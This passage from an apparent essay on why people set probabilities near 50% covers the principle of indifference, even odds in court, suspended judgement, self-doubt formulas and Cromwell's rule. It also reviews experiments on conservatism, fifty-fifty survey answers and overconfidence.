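*Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes two versions of the principle. In the weaker version, which Keynes and White support, people should give equal credence to claims for which their evidence is symmetrical. In the stronger version, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended, having no evidence is enough to make all the possibilities a person recognizes symmetrical. Only the stronger version sets a credence from ignorance alone, and that credence changes when the person recognizes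 a new possibility.

### Even odds in court

Judge Richard Posner proposed that an unbiased judge or juror should begin a case with odds of 1:1 that the plaintiff or prosecutor is right. Friedman, who shares Posner's enthusiasm for Bayes' theorem, thinks this is a serious error. He argues that a claim isn't as likely as not merely because someone has stated it. Before hearing any evidence, a rational person would give low odds to the claim that it literally rained cats and dogs yesterday and high odds to the claim that today's mountains will still exist tomorrow. Friedman also thinks that even odds conflict with the presumption of innocence.

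Starting from even odds can mislead a juror as badly as it misleads the blood donor with a positive HIV test. Suppose one of the 100,000 adults in a town committed a robbery, and the only evidence against the defendant is that he has a trait the robber is known to have. One innocent person in 20 also has it, so the evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 20. A juror who starts at 1:1 ends up 95% sure that the defendant did it. A juror who starts at 1 in 100,000, as for any other adult in the town, ends up at 0.02%, because about 5,000 innocent people have the trait too. The police probably had reasons for choosing this man, so 0.02% may be far too low. But the prosecution has to present those reasons in court, and a juror who starts at 50% counts them before hearing them.

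In a civil case the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Clermont (2019), in *Staying Faithful to the Standards of Proof*, points out that if jurors started at 50%, a "feather's weight" of evidence would arguably be enough to win against a defendant who said nothing. The law requires more. Neither Clermont nor Friedman regards even odds as a neutral starting point, but their remedies differ. Clermont wants jurors to set ordinary probability aside and compare how strongly they believe the claim with how strongly they disbelieve it.

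### Suspending judgement

Some people who say "I don't know" would object that they are suspending judgement, not giving the claim a probability. Jane Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that this is an attitude in its own right, and that it takes more than having no belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they weren't agnostic about it. A person also isn't agnostic about a question if he starts to think about it, is interrupted by a phone call and forgets it. Friedman adds that a person can suspend judgement while favouring one side, which makes 50% a poor translation of "I don't know".

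Thomas Raleigh's *Suspending is Believing* sets out another of her arguments. Suppose that, for each of seven obscure medieval battles, a reader who has never heard of it suspends judgement about whether the attackers won. It seems reasonable for the reader to suspend judgement about whether the attackers won all seven too, having not looked that up either. If suspending judgement meant having a credence near 50%, the reader's credence would have to be near 50% both for each battle and for all seven together. But if the battles are independent, 50% for each means less than 1% for all seven.

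Someone might answer that the reader does have an opinion about the seven battles together, which is that a clean sweep is unlikely. A lottery is harder to dismiss. A ticket holder can be almost certain that her ticket will lose and still decline to judge that it has lost until she sees the result.

Raleigh himself holds that to suspend judgement is to believe that one can't yet tell whether the claim is true. A person can believe that whether their credence in the claim is 1%, 50% or 90%. Andrew del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, rejects one of Jane Friedman's arguments but agrees with her that no precise credence amounts to suspended judgement. He also describes two ways of having no evidence. Philo has a ticket and doesn't know what it is for, or even whether it belongs to a lottery. Sophie has a lottery ticket and knows how many tickets there are and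 that exactly one will win, but has no reason to think it will be hers. Sophie can work out her probability of winning, which is usually very small, but Philo has no obvious basis for any number, including 50%.

If Philo has to give a figure anyway, for a survey or to decide whether to sell the ticket, he will have to use what he knows about tickets in general, including that most tickets people find in drawers are worth nothing.

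### Balanced evidence and scant evidence

A credence of 50% can rest on a great deal of evidence or on hardly any. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence the "weight of argument". Peden (2018) keeps this phrase because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean how far the evidence favours one side. The philosopher James Joyce calls this the balance of the evidence. He argues that a credence reflects the balance directly, while the weight shows mainly in how firmly the credence holds when new evidence arrives.

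One coin may have any bias, and all biases seem equally likely. Another coin has been tossed 1,000 times and landed heads 500 times. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of another head rises to 92% for the first coin (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession) but only to 50.5% for the second.

Balanced evidence is therefore a reason to be near 50%, while scant evidence is a reason to expect one's credence to change, whether it is 2% or 50%. Joyce and others have proposed representing scant evidence by a range of credences instead of a single one. This distinguishes the weight of evidence from its balance, but a person who knows nothing can't start with the whole range from 0% to 100%, because she would never learn anything. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 64 would raise every credence inside the range, but the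 range would still run from 0% to 100%.

Engineers who track satellites have run into this problem. Suppose two satellites are in danger if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and tracking puts the miss distance at 15 metres, with some measurement error. If we simplify to one dimension and assume normally distributed errors, the probability of a dangerous pass is as follows.

| Typical tracking error | Probability of a dangerous pass |
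|---|---|
| 1 metre | almost 0 |
| 5 metres | 16% |
| 15 metres | 32% |
| 100 metres | 8% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.8% |

*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, takes an example from a technical paper on satellite conjunctions. As data on the satellites' positions get worse, the calculated probability of a collision first rises, because the satellites might be closer than they look. It then falls, because they could be almost anywhere and most possible positions are far apart. An engineer who wanted to report a low risk could use a worse radar. The paper calls it "counterintuitive in the extreme" that worse data should seem to make satellites safer. The post concludes that it is a mistake to treat uncertainty about where the satellites are as if it were real variation in their paths.

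Several readers disagreed, and they seem to be right about the probability itself. Two satellites picked at random almost never collide, so someone with no useful data about a pair should give a low probability to a collision. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can be nearly certain of not winning. The danger lies in how people use the number. One reader imagined a control room in which the instruments show a 70% chance that the satellites are safe and a colleague offers 99.9%, on the grounds that pairs of satellites hardly ever collide. The colleague's number is higher but rests on far less evidence, and nobody should cancel the measurements because of it. The technical paper's own remedy takes account of this. Operators draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite and move one of them whenever the regions overlap, which caps the rate of collisions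 but leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres if the data are poor.

The post also gives a sounder warning, that not knowing much about a frequency does nothing to keep it above 10%. Someone who says "I don't know much about this, but it would be overconfident to go below 10%" could be estimating a frequency that is really one in a thousand. The post's example comes from the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. The company Rootclaim treated one feature of the virus's genome as 20 times as likely if the virus came from a laboratory. That figure relied on a seemingly cautious guess that researchers adding such a feature would do it in this particular way 10% of the time. If the real rate were one in a thousand, the factor would fall to 0.2, and the feature would count against a laboratory origin.

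### Caution and the worst case

In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", William James observed that people forming opinions want both to believe what is true and to avoid error, and that these aims conflict. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could succeed by believing nothing. James thought that people weigh the two aims differently depending on their temperament, and he had little patience with those who always put avoiding error first.

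The same conflict arises with credences. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 90% risks a much larger loss than a forecast of 50%, whose loss is the same whatever happens. Someone who wants above all to avoid a very bad score should say 50%.

Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, turns this into a general argument. A person with no evidence who departs from equal credences, he argues, risks more inaccuracy than she needs to. The proof is short for the Brier loss. Suppose there are n possibilities and the credences in them add up to 1. Add the squared gaps for all the possibilities, as Brier did. If the true possibility is one to which she gave credence q, her loss is

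1 − 2q + (the sum of the squares of all her credences)

The loss is greatest when the possibility with the smallest credence turns out to be true. The smallest credence can't be more than 1/n, and the sum of the squares can't be less than 1/n, since equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. So the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 2/n + 1/n, or 1 − 1/n. Only equal credences achieve this minimum. With three colours of ball, a third on each gives a worst-case loss of 0.67, while 50% on red and 25% on each of the others gives 0.88.

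With three colours, then, the cautious credence in red is a third, and 50% is risky. The argument also shares the problem of how to list the possibilities, because the safest credence in red depends on whether the person counts two or three.

Before any evidence has arrived, a person may have no better guide than the worst case, but judging credences that way afterwards gives absurd results. Suppose a team two goals up has a 97% chance of avoiding defeat. A viewer who gives it that chance risks a loss of 0.94, while one who says 50% never loses more than 0.25. Over many such matches, however, the first viewer's loss averages 0.03 and the second's 0.25. If people always minimized their worst-case loss, they would say 50% about every yes-or-no question until the evidence amounted to proof. Pettigrew applied the rule only to a person's initial credences, and left her to update them in the normal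 way.

Spreading credence equally over all possibilities can prevent us from learning from experience. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin of unknown bias 11 times, and we give equal credence to each of the 2,048 possible sequences. After ten heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, so our credence in heads on the last toss is still 50%. We have learned nothing about the last toss from the first ten, and the same would be true after any number of tosses. Wayne Myrvold made this objection in *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017). He also examined a rule that takes a weighted mean of the worst and best cases, and found that it permits some learning from experience, but not of the kind one would expect. Pettigrew used to hold that rationality requires uniform starting credences. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he holds only that rationality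 permits them, along with the scepticism about learning that they bring.

Even for a yes-or-no question, the safest credence isn't always 50%. The philosopher Boris Babic measures the risk of a credence by its exposure to losses of accuracy, and shows that the least risky credence depends on how much a person minds each kind of error. It is 50% if she minds confidence in a falsehood exactly as much as doubt about a truth, and some other value if she doesn't. Winkler's scoring rule, which he adjusted to the base rate, illustrates this. With a base rate of 5%, a forecast of 5% is risk-free because it scores 0 whatever happens, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.72 if the event happens and −0.27 if it doesn't.

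Caution can also be an opinion about the world. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes two people who hear the same testimony against a defendant. The more cautious one starts with a higher credence that witnesses are unreliable, so she ends up 80% sure of the defendant's guilt while the other is 90% sure. Her caution moves her towards the middle in this case, but if the witness had given the defendant an alibi, the same distrust would have left her more confident of guilt than the other person. People can investigate how often witnesses make mistakes, so one of the two may be wrong about it.

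### When the argument itself may be wrong

Doubt about one's own reasoning is the best of the arguments for moving a credence, and it has a formula. Suppose someone has an argument for a claim. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the claim could be true in both cases. The probability of the claim is therefore the probability that it is true and the argument sound, plus the probability that it is true and the argument unsound. Writing each part as a product gives

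P(claim) = P(claim | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(claim | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that". *Suspiciously balanced evidence* recommends using this formula in two stages. First follow the evidence wherever it leads, without embarrassment about extreme results. Then estimate separately how likely the whole approach is to be right, and combine the two when a decision requires a final number. In the post's example, a person is 90% sure that her approach is right, and thinks the claim 75% likely to be true if it isn't. Her final credence is then 0.9 times her first estimate, plus 0.075. If the argument by itself gave 0%, she should say 7.5%, and if it gave 100%, she should say 97.5%. All her credences end up between these limits.

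The 75% is her fallback, the credence she would have without the argument. If she is 90% sure of her argument, she moves a tenth of the way from her first estimate to the fallback, whatever its value. The next table shows her final credence for three fallbacks.

| Estimate from the argument | Fallback 75% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 89.2% |
| 60% | 61.5% | 59% | 54.1% |
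| 1% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 1% |

Self-doubt raises an estimate of 60% if the fallback is 75%, which takes it further from 50%. An estimate of 1% does not change if the fallback is also 1%. People who say "I might be wrong, so I'll move towards 50%" have chosen a fallback of 50%, often without noticing, and they need a separate reason for that choice.

The post also warns against confusing "my argument is wrong" with "my conclusion is false". In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found an error in it 11 years later, but the theorem was true, and others proved it in 1976. A person who gives her conclusion no chance of being true if her argument fails will usually underestimate its probability. The exception is a very specific conclusion, such as the exact date of a stock market crash, which is unlikely to be true if the argument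 for it fails.

In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied the formula to scientific assessments of catastrophic risk, such as those for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that when a disaster's probability is calculated as one in a billion, the chance that the underlying argument is flawed may matter more than that figure. They cited the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which was far more powerful than calculated because its designers had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as inert.

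Suppose the safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The overall risk then depends on the fallback, which is the risk we assume if the argument is flawed. If the fallback is 50%, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. If it is one in a million, on the grounds that physics experiments hardly ever threaten the planet, the overall risk is about two in a billion. The chance of a flaw is the same in both cases, but the results differ by a factor of 250,000, because the estimate of a very small risk depends almost entirely on the fallback.

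Scott Alexander made a similar case in two essays. In the first, he imagined an election model that gives the incumbent more than a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should bet at those odds, because models fail far more often than once in a billion elections. The second essay addressed readers who put the chance of dangerous superintelligent AI at one in a million. To justify that figure, he wrote, a person would have to make a million similar predictions about technology and get only one wrong.

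Alexander granted in the same essay that some predictions pass this test easily. Anyone could fill the 27 volumes with the names of lottery players who won't win next week. An extreme credence is safe in this case because the predictor knows how the lottery works. So the test rules out extreme credences based on a feeling of certainty but allows those based on a well-understood process. It is much harder to apply to cases in between, where the result depends on which predictions count as similar.

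An Italian court convicted Amanda Knox, an American student, of murder in 2009, and Italy's highest court cleared her in 2015. While the case was still open, users of LessWrong gave an average probability of 35% that she was guilty. One user who had studied the case in detail put it at about one in a thousand. Alexander asked whether that user could judge a thousand trials in which LessWrong's average was 35% and be wrong only once. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* sides with the user, because many of the others had admitted that they hadn't looked into the case closely. Their 35% was an estimate for a controversial conviction they knew little about. The better comparison would be with trials that a careful person had studied and found clear-cut. We still don't know whether anyone could recognize a thousand clear-cut trials with only one mistake, and Knox's acquittal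 can't settle that because it is only one case.

Disagreement is another reason for self-doubt, because an equally informed friend who reaches the opposite conclusion may have spotted a flaw in the argument. How far to move towards the friend's credence is a separate question. Under the formula, the listener only has to lower her confidence in the argument by as much as the disagreement warrants.

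### Cromwell's rule

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland and begged its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The statistician Dennis Lindley named a rule after him: people should never give a claim a credence of exactly 0 or 1 unless it is a logical truth or falsehood. Lindley's example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He was willing to give it a credence of one in a million, but not 0, because a credence of 0 would stay at 0 even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

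People sometimes cite Cromwell's rule as a reason to avoid extreme credences, but the rule excludes only credences of 0 and 1 in claims that logic alone doesn't settle. It allows Lindley's example of a one-in-a-million credence that the moon is made of green cheese. That credence is about −20 bits in log odds, so twenty independent pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds would raise it to about even. Testing a sample of the cheese in a laboratory would provide much stronger evidence than that.

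The rule against giving any possibility a credence of 0 can't hold without exception, even in theory. Del Rio discusses the exact length of a table, which could be 2 metres, 2.1 metres, 2.01 metres or any of more possibilities than anyone could list. Credences in these lengths can't add up to more than 1, so a person must give almost all of them a credence of 0. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody measures a table to infinitely many decimal places, and the claim that its length is between 1.99 and 2.01 metres can have a positive credence.

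### Why so many questions seem evenly balanced

The post *Suspiciously balanced evidence* asks readers for their credences on several questions, including whether most of the world's electricity will come from renewable sources in 2040 and whether American shares will beat inflation by more than 5% a year over the next decade. The author expects thoughtful people to answer mostly between 10% and 90%. Answers in that range imply that the total evidence on each question comes to no more than about three bits in either direction. The puzzle is why the evidence should be so evenly balanced so often.

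If people had a lot of independent evidence about most questions, their credences would rarely stay near the middle. Suppose that each clue about a question is either twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, or twice as likely if it is false as if it is true, and that the clues are independent. Someone who starts at 50% and sees ten clues will end up with a credence between 10% and 90% on about 42% of questions. With 100 clues, she will end up in that range on fewer than one question in a thousand.

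The post offers three explanations for moderate credences, the third less respectable than the first two. The author picked questions that people regard as open. People may also be moving their credences toward the middle to allow for mistakes in their reasoning, which is sensible, though few do it in any principled way. Or they may have learned that stating a probability looks sophisticated, and say "70%" when they feel vaguely confident but haven't weighed anything.

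Most of the readers who replied favoured the first explanation. When the evidence on a question is overwhelming, people call the answer a fact and stop discussing it, so nobody asks for credences on whether chairs exist, for example. One reader added that a middling credence can come from a lack of evidence as well as from balanced evidence, and that it isn't odd to have little evidence on millions of questions, especially about the future of an economy. This fits the calculation above, in which ten independent clues leave plenty of room for doubt and 100 don't.

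The author found it especially suspicious that the answers would still have fallen between 10% and 90% if the question about shares had specified 3% or 7% instead of 5%. The selection of open questions explains this too. Returns over a decade are hard to predict, so a person whose best guess is 5% a year, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, should give probabilities of 66%, 50% and 34% to beating 3%, 5% and 7%. She should also give less than 1% to beating 20%, but nobody asked about 20%.

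The author accepted that selection might explain more than the post had allowed, but not that it explained everything, because some questions are still considered open even as a lot of evidence about them accumulates. People who continue to say 60% about such a question may be treating its open status as evidence. It is some evidence, since questions that informed people still argue about are harder on average than those they have dropped. But it is only one piece among many, and anyone who has studied the rest shouldn't let it cancel them out.

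## Experiments on how people use the middle of the scale

Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested where people put their credences on the scale. In some experiments people stay too close to the middle, and in others their credences are far more extreme than their knowledge justifies.

### When "50" means "no idea"

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and suspiciously many had answered 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies to find out why. The excess appeared when people could write any number but disappeared when they had a scale with explicit options. Some people who write "50" are apparently thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and mean that they have no idea.

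A few such answers can badly distort a survey's average. Suppose 80 people out of 100 put the chance of some illness at 3%, and the other 20 say 50% because they don't know. The average is 12.4%, about four times what everyone with an opinion said, and a reader might conclude that the public exaggerates the risk. For a very likely event, the same 50% answers would lower the average instead.

Bruine de Bruin et al. (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, studied who answers 50, and when, in a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers gave this answer more often. People gave it less often when asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm than when asked about the risk to one person. They gave it more often for events they felt unable to control.

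Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked people what they meant by their answers. The 1,020 respondents gave the probability of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. They were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving other answers. The probabilities given by people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, making them poorer indicators of health.

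Some people who answer 50% mean it, so researchers can't just delete the 50s. In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) developed two ways to estimate how many 50s a numbered scale would have produced and redistribute the excess among other answers. They applied both to the judgments of experts on groundwater pollution. Economists find the same cluster of 50s in surveys of people's expectations, and according to *What can we learn from the fifties?* they are "particularly embarrassed" by it.

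Vague words can also lead people to answer 50%. In an online experiment, 1,202 adults from Canada and the United States read a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Most of them had just seen NATO's official scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Among those whose report used only the words, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". These readers were at least six times as likely to answer 50% as people whose report gave the range in numbers.

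About 11% of the people who saw only words also gave 50% as both the lowest and the highest probability that the analyst could have meant, compared with 0.3% of those who saw numbers. They probably couldn't turn the word into a number, although taken literally they were claiming to know exactly what the analyst thought. They answered on a slider that ran from 0 to 100, so a visible scale doesn't always remove the excess of 50% answers. In this experiment, the people who said 50 were no worse with numbers than the others.

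### Too little movement from strong evidence

People also stay near the middle when they have good evidence and clear instructions. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) gives the standard example. One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

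The odds start at 1:1. Each red chip multiplies them by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the eight red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30:1, a probability of 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%. Someone who answers 70% has changed her estimate only as much after 12 chips as she should have after a single red one. In log odds, she has moved 1.2 bits instead of 4.9.

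Edwards called this pattern conservatism. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report for the US Air Force, describes how his laboratory found it in a complicated radar game and then looked for it in the simplest task they could devise. Five students watched 24 sequences of 20 chips drawn from bags. They knew the mix of chips in each bag, but they revised their estimates as if a 70/30 bag were somewhere between 50/50 and 60/40. When the correct probability was above 99.9%, they said 80% to 90%.

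The scale itself may have limited their answers, since it ends at 100% and leaves little room above 90%. To check this, the laboratory split 15 students into three groups. One group showed their probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs. The other two gave odds, which have no upper limit, one by stating them aloud and the other by moving a pointer along a logarithmic scale. The students who used odds answered as if the evidence, measured in log odds, were about a third as strong as it was, and those who used washers answered as if it were less than a quarter as strong. In the example with 12 chips, treating the evidence as a third as strong would give an answer of 76%.

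*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people learned more when they were paid for accuracy, but were usually still conservative. Edwards reported that payment by a logarithmic or linear rule gave better estimates than no payment, while payment by a quadratic rule gave slightly worse ones. The linear rule may have helped only because it rewarded people for claiming certainty, which offset their caution.

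Edwards suspected that people have trouble combining many pieces of evidence, so he proposed that military staff judge how strongly each report supported each hypothesis and let a computer multiply the results. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, argued instead that people may draw the right conclusion but be reluctant to state extreme odds.

Some of the caution could be sensible. Outside the laboratory, new evidence often just repeats earlier evidence. Edwards's report gives the example of someone who sees John in the office, looks again and sees John again. Nobody would conclude that two people are there. A participant might also suspect that the experimenter isn't drawing the chips at random (in Edwards's laboratory, some of the draws were prepared in advance). But her suspicion would have to be very strong to explain the typical answer.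 Suppose she would say 97% if the draws were random and 50% if they were uninformative. To answer 75%, she would have to think it almost as likely as not that they were uninformative.

### Doubt about one's own arithmetic

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, tested whether people stay near the middle because they don't trust their own calculations. In one experiment, 500 people saw one, three or five balls drawn from one of two bags and estimated the probability that the balls came from a particular bag. They knew the bags' contents and the chance that the computer had picked each bag, which ranged from 1% to 99%. Accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $10. After each answer, they said how certain they were that the correct probability lay within one percentage point of it. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that certainty, so it is 20% for a person who is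 80% certain.

People with more cognitive uncertainty gave answers closer to 50%. The table shows the average answers implied by Enke and Graeber's fitted line.

| Correct probability | Answer with no cognitive uncertainty | Answer with 50% cognitive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 31% |
| 90% | 83% | 70% |

To test whether difficulty causes the moderation, which a correlation like this can't show, Enke and Graeber also made the problem harder without changing how informative the balls were. They replaced percentages with arithmetic expressions, such as (7×6÷2 − 11)% for 10%. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 48% and answers moved closer to the middle, although the arithmetic was the only new reason for caution.

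Moving towards 50% was a fairly good response to that difficulty in this experiment. The chance that the computer had picked a given bag was high as often as it was low, so the correct answers were centred on 50%, and a participant who couldn't do the sum had no better fallback. But people do something similar when the correct answers aren't symmetric around 50%. When 1,000 people answered an unpaid question about the American stock market, the less certain ones again overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones, judged by historical returns.

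The point people fall back on also seems to depend on how the question is asked. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) had 101 people estimate their chance of ranking first in a random group of four. The true chances had to average 25%. Participants who divided 100% between ranking first and not ranking first gave themselves a 38% chance of ranking first on average, while those who divided it among all four ranks gave themselves 22%. A researcher who used only the two-way question would have called the participants overconfident.

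Zihlmann assumes that each answer is a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal split over the options offered, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. The average answers in the two groups differed by 16 points, compared with 25 points for the equal splits, so the equal split has a weight of about 0.64. The real belief then has a weight of 0.36 and works out to about 17% in both groups. By this estimate, the participants were underconfident. The result depends on the equal split having the same weight in both groups, which nobody can observe directly.

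The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. The 2,477 people in the German central bank's panel gave inflation between −2% and 2% an average probability of 6% or 9%, depending on how the question divided the possibilities. Similarly, 415 sports bettors gave a team an average chance of winning of 38% or 46%. Enke and Graeber had mixed results when they made a similar change from two possibilities to ten, so the size of the effect probably varies from task to task. Still, someone who falls back on an equal split makes the same mistake as the person with the urn who lets the number of named colours set her credence in red.

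### Weak signals and strong ones

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviewed the bag experiments and called underinference, or learning too little from evidence, "by far the dominant direction of bias". Its appendix lists more than 500 experimental conditions with two bags and mirror-image contents, but in none of them was a single draw weaker evidence than one from a 60/40 bag. Those conditions therefore don't show whether people also learn too little from weaker draws.

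In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested 500 people on 16 strengths of evidence. Each problem started at 50% and gave the participant one signal. People moved too far from 50% when the correct answer was below about 64%, and not far enough when it was above that. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong.

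The researchers' explanation is that people know which way a signal points but perceive its strength imprecisely, and so treat every signal as closer to medium strength than it is. If S is the signal's strength in log odds, using natural logarithms, their fitted formula for its perceived strength is

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

We can use the formula to work out the typical answer for any signal.

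| Correct answer | Answer implied by the formula |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 83% |

After drawing one red chip from a 70/30 bag, a person should be 70% confident, and the formula gives 68%. That two-point error is far too small to explain why people who have seen 12 chips say 75% instead of 97%. Most of the shortfall must come from how people combine the evidence from several chips, as Edwards suspected. When Augenblick and colleagues varied the number of signals in another part of their experiment, people responded too little to the number. Enke and Graeber's participants were likewise more certain of their answer after seeing one blue ball than after seeing two blue balls and a red one, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

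Edwards's laboratory had noticed in 1965 that people treat weak evidence differently from strong evidence. Twenty students played a war game in which messages from an agent bore on four possible enemy attacks. Some messages were almost worthless because each was about as likely under one kind of attack as under another. Students who had already worked with stronger messages became too confident when they received these, while students who started with the worthless messages were slightly too cautious. Earlier experience therefore affected how strong the messages seemed.

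People with money at stake show a similar pattern. In prediction markets no one knows the correct probability, but Augenblick and colleagues found a way to test prices without it. When a rational person changes her beliefs, the squared changes should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1−p), where p is the probability she assigns. Suppose she is at 50%, and news will take her to 40% or 60% with equal probability. The squared change is 0.01 either way, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. If a price goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50%, its squared changes add up to 0.02, but uncertainty has not fallen. This can happen by chance, but if it happens consistently, traders are overreacting.

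The researchers applied this test to more than 20,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much long before the result, when traders learn little from a day's news or a minute's play, and too little near the end, when news is more informative. The researchers couldn't measure the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time remaining as a substitute. Option prices also partly reflect traders' dislike of risk. Despite these limitations, the laboratory result is hard to dismiss as a product of small rewards and unfamiliar bags.

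### Too sure of general knowledge

In quizzes, people's credences are usually too far from the middle of the scale. In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and what odds they would give that they were right. People were right more often when they gave higher odds, but their accuracy rose by much less than those odds implied.

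| Stated odds of being right | Implied probability | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000:1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000:1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

People who gave odds of a million to one should have said nine to one. In log odds, they claimed about 20 bits of evidence when they had about three. Participants were also willing to stake money on their confidence, so they weren't just careless with large numbers. The researchers thought people reconstruct much of what they "remember" from fragments, and forget that the reconstruction could be wrong.

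In the bag experiments, participants are shown the evidence and know exactly how reliable it is. In a quiz, they have to recall the evidence themselves, and a wrong fact can feel as certain as a right one. This helps to explain why people can give too little weight to the evidence in the bag experiments, yet trust their memory far too much in a quiz.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. In another study from 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people guess whether European or Asian children had made certain drawings. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. The gap shrank with easier questions, and when people got more than about 80% of the answers right, they were often underconfident. Confidence varies less than accuracy does, so the same people can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

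The way quiz questions are chosen can affect how overconfident people appear. In 1991, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave German students pairs of cities and asked which had more inhabitants. When the researchers drew the cities at random, the students were right 72% of the time and their average confidence was 71%. On general-knowledge questions chosen in the usual way, they were right 53% of the time and their average confidence was 67%. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, and clues that usually work, such as having heard of a city, fail more often on those questions. But the questions that matter in life aren't drawn at random either, and a person who faces an unusually hard set of them will still be overconfident.

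### How the same answers can show both errors

In 1994, the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out that the two traditions sort their data differently. Researchers who use bags group cases by their correct probability and average the answers in each group, while those who use quizzes group answers by their stated probability and count how many are right. Erev and his colleagues reanalysed three studies and found that a single set of answers could look underconfident when sorted the first way and overconfident when sorted the second. They reproduced both patterns with a model in which people judge accurately but add random errors when they report their judgments.

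Suppose a forecaster answers 500 questions about events with true chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with 100 questions at each level. When the true chance is 30%, 50% or 70%, she gives the right figure half the time, goes one level too high a quarter of the time, and goes one level too low a quarter of the time. When it is 10% or 90%, she gives the right figure three quarters of the time and otherwise answers one level too close to 50%.

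| Level | Average forecast for events with this true chance | Share of events that happen after this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 85% | 85% |

A forecaster can look both underconfident and overconfident even if her mistakes lean towards neither caution nor boldness. Of 100 events with a 90% chance, she forecasts 90% for 75 and 70% for the other 25. Her average forecast for these events is 85%, so she looks underconfident. She also forecasts 90% for 25 events that have only a 70% chance. About 85 of the 100 events she puts at 90% therefore happen, which makes her look overconfident.

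A forecaster who wants to correct her forecasts can't use the averages in the middle column, because nobody knows the true chances in advance. She does know her own forecasts, so she can use the right-hand column and replace 90% with 85%. But she should move towards the average true chance for her questions, which is 50% here only because of how we chose them. If the true chances had run from 50% to 90%, and she had kept her forecasts within that range, events that she put at 50% would have happened 55% of the time, so she should have replaced 50% with 55%, moving away from the centre of the scale.

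Random error doesn't explain everything. Four of the five students in Edwards's simplest task gave very consistent answers that were too cautious. Enke and Graeber found that harder sums changed people's average answers, but they leave open whether this reflects more random error or a deliberate retreat to the middle. Someone who bets at a million to one and loses one time in ten will go broke whether the cause is bias or random error.

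### From bags of chips to real forecasts

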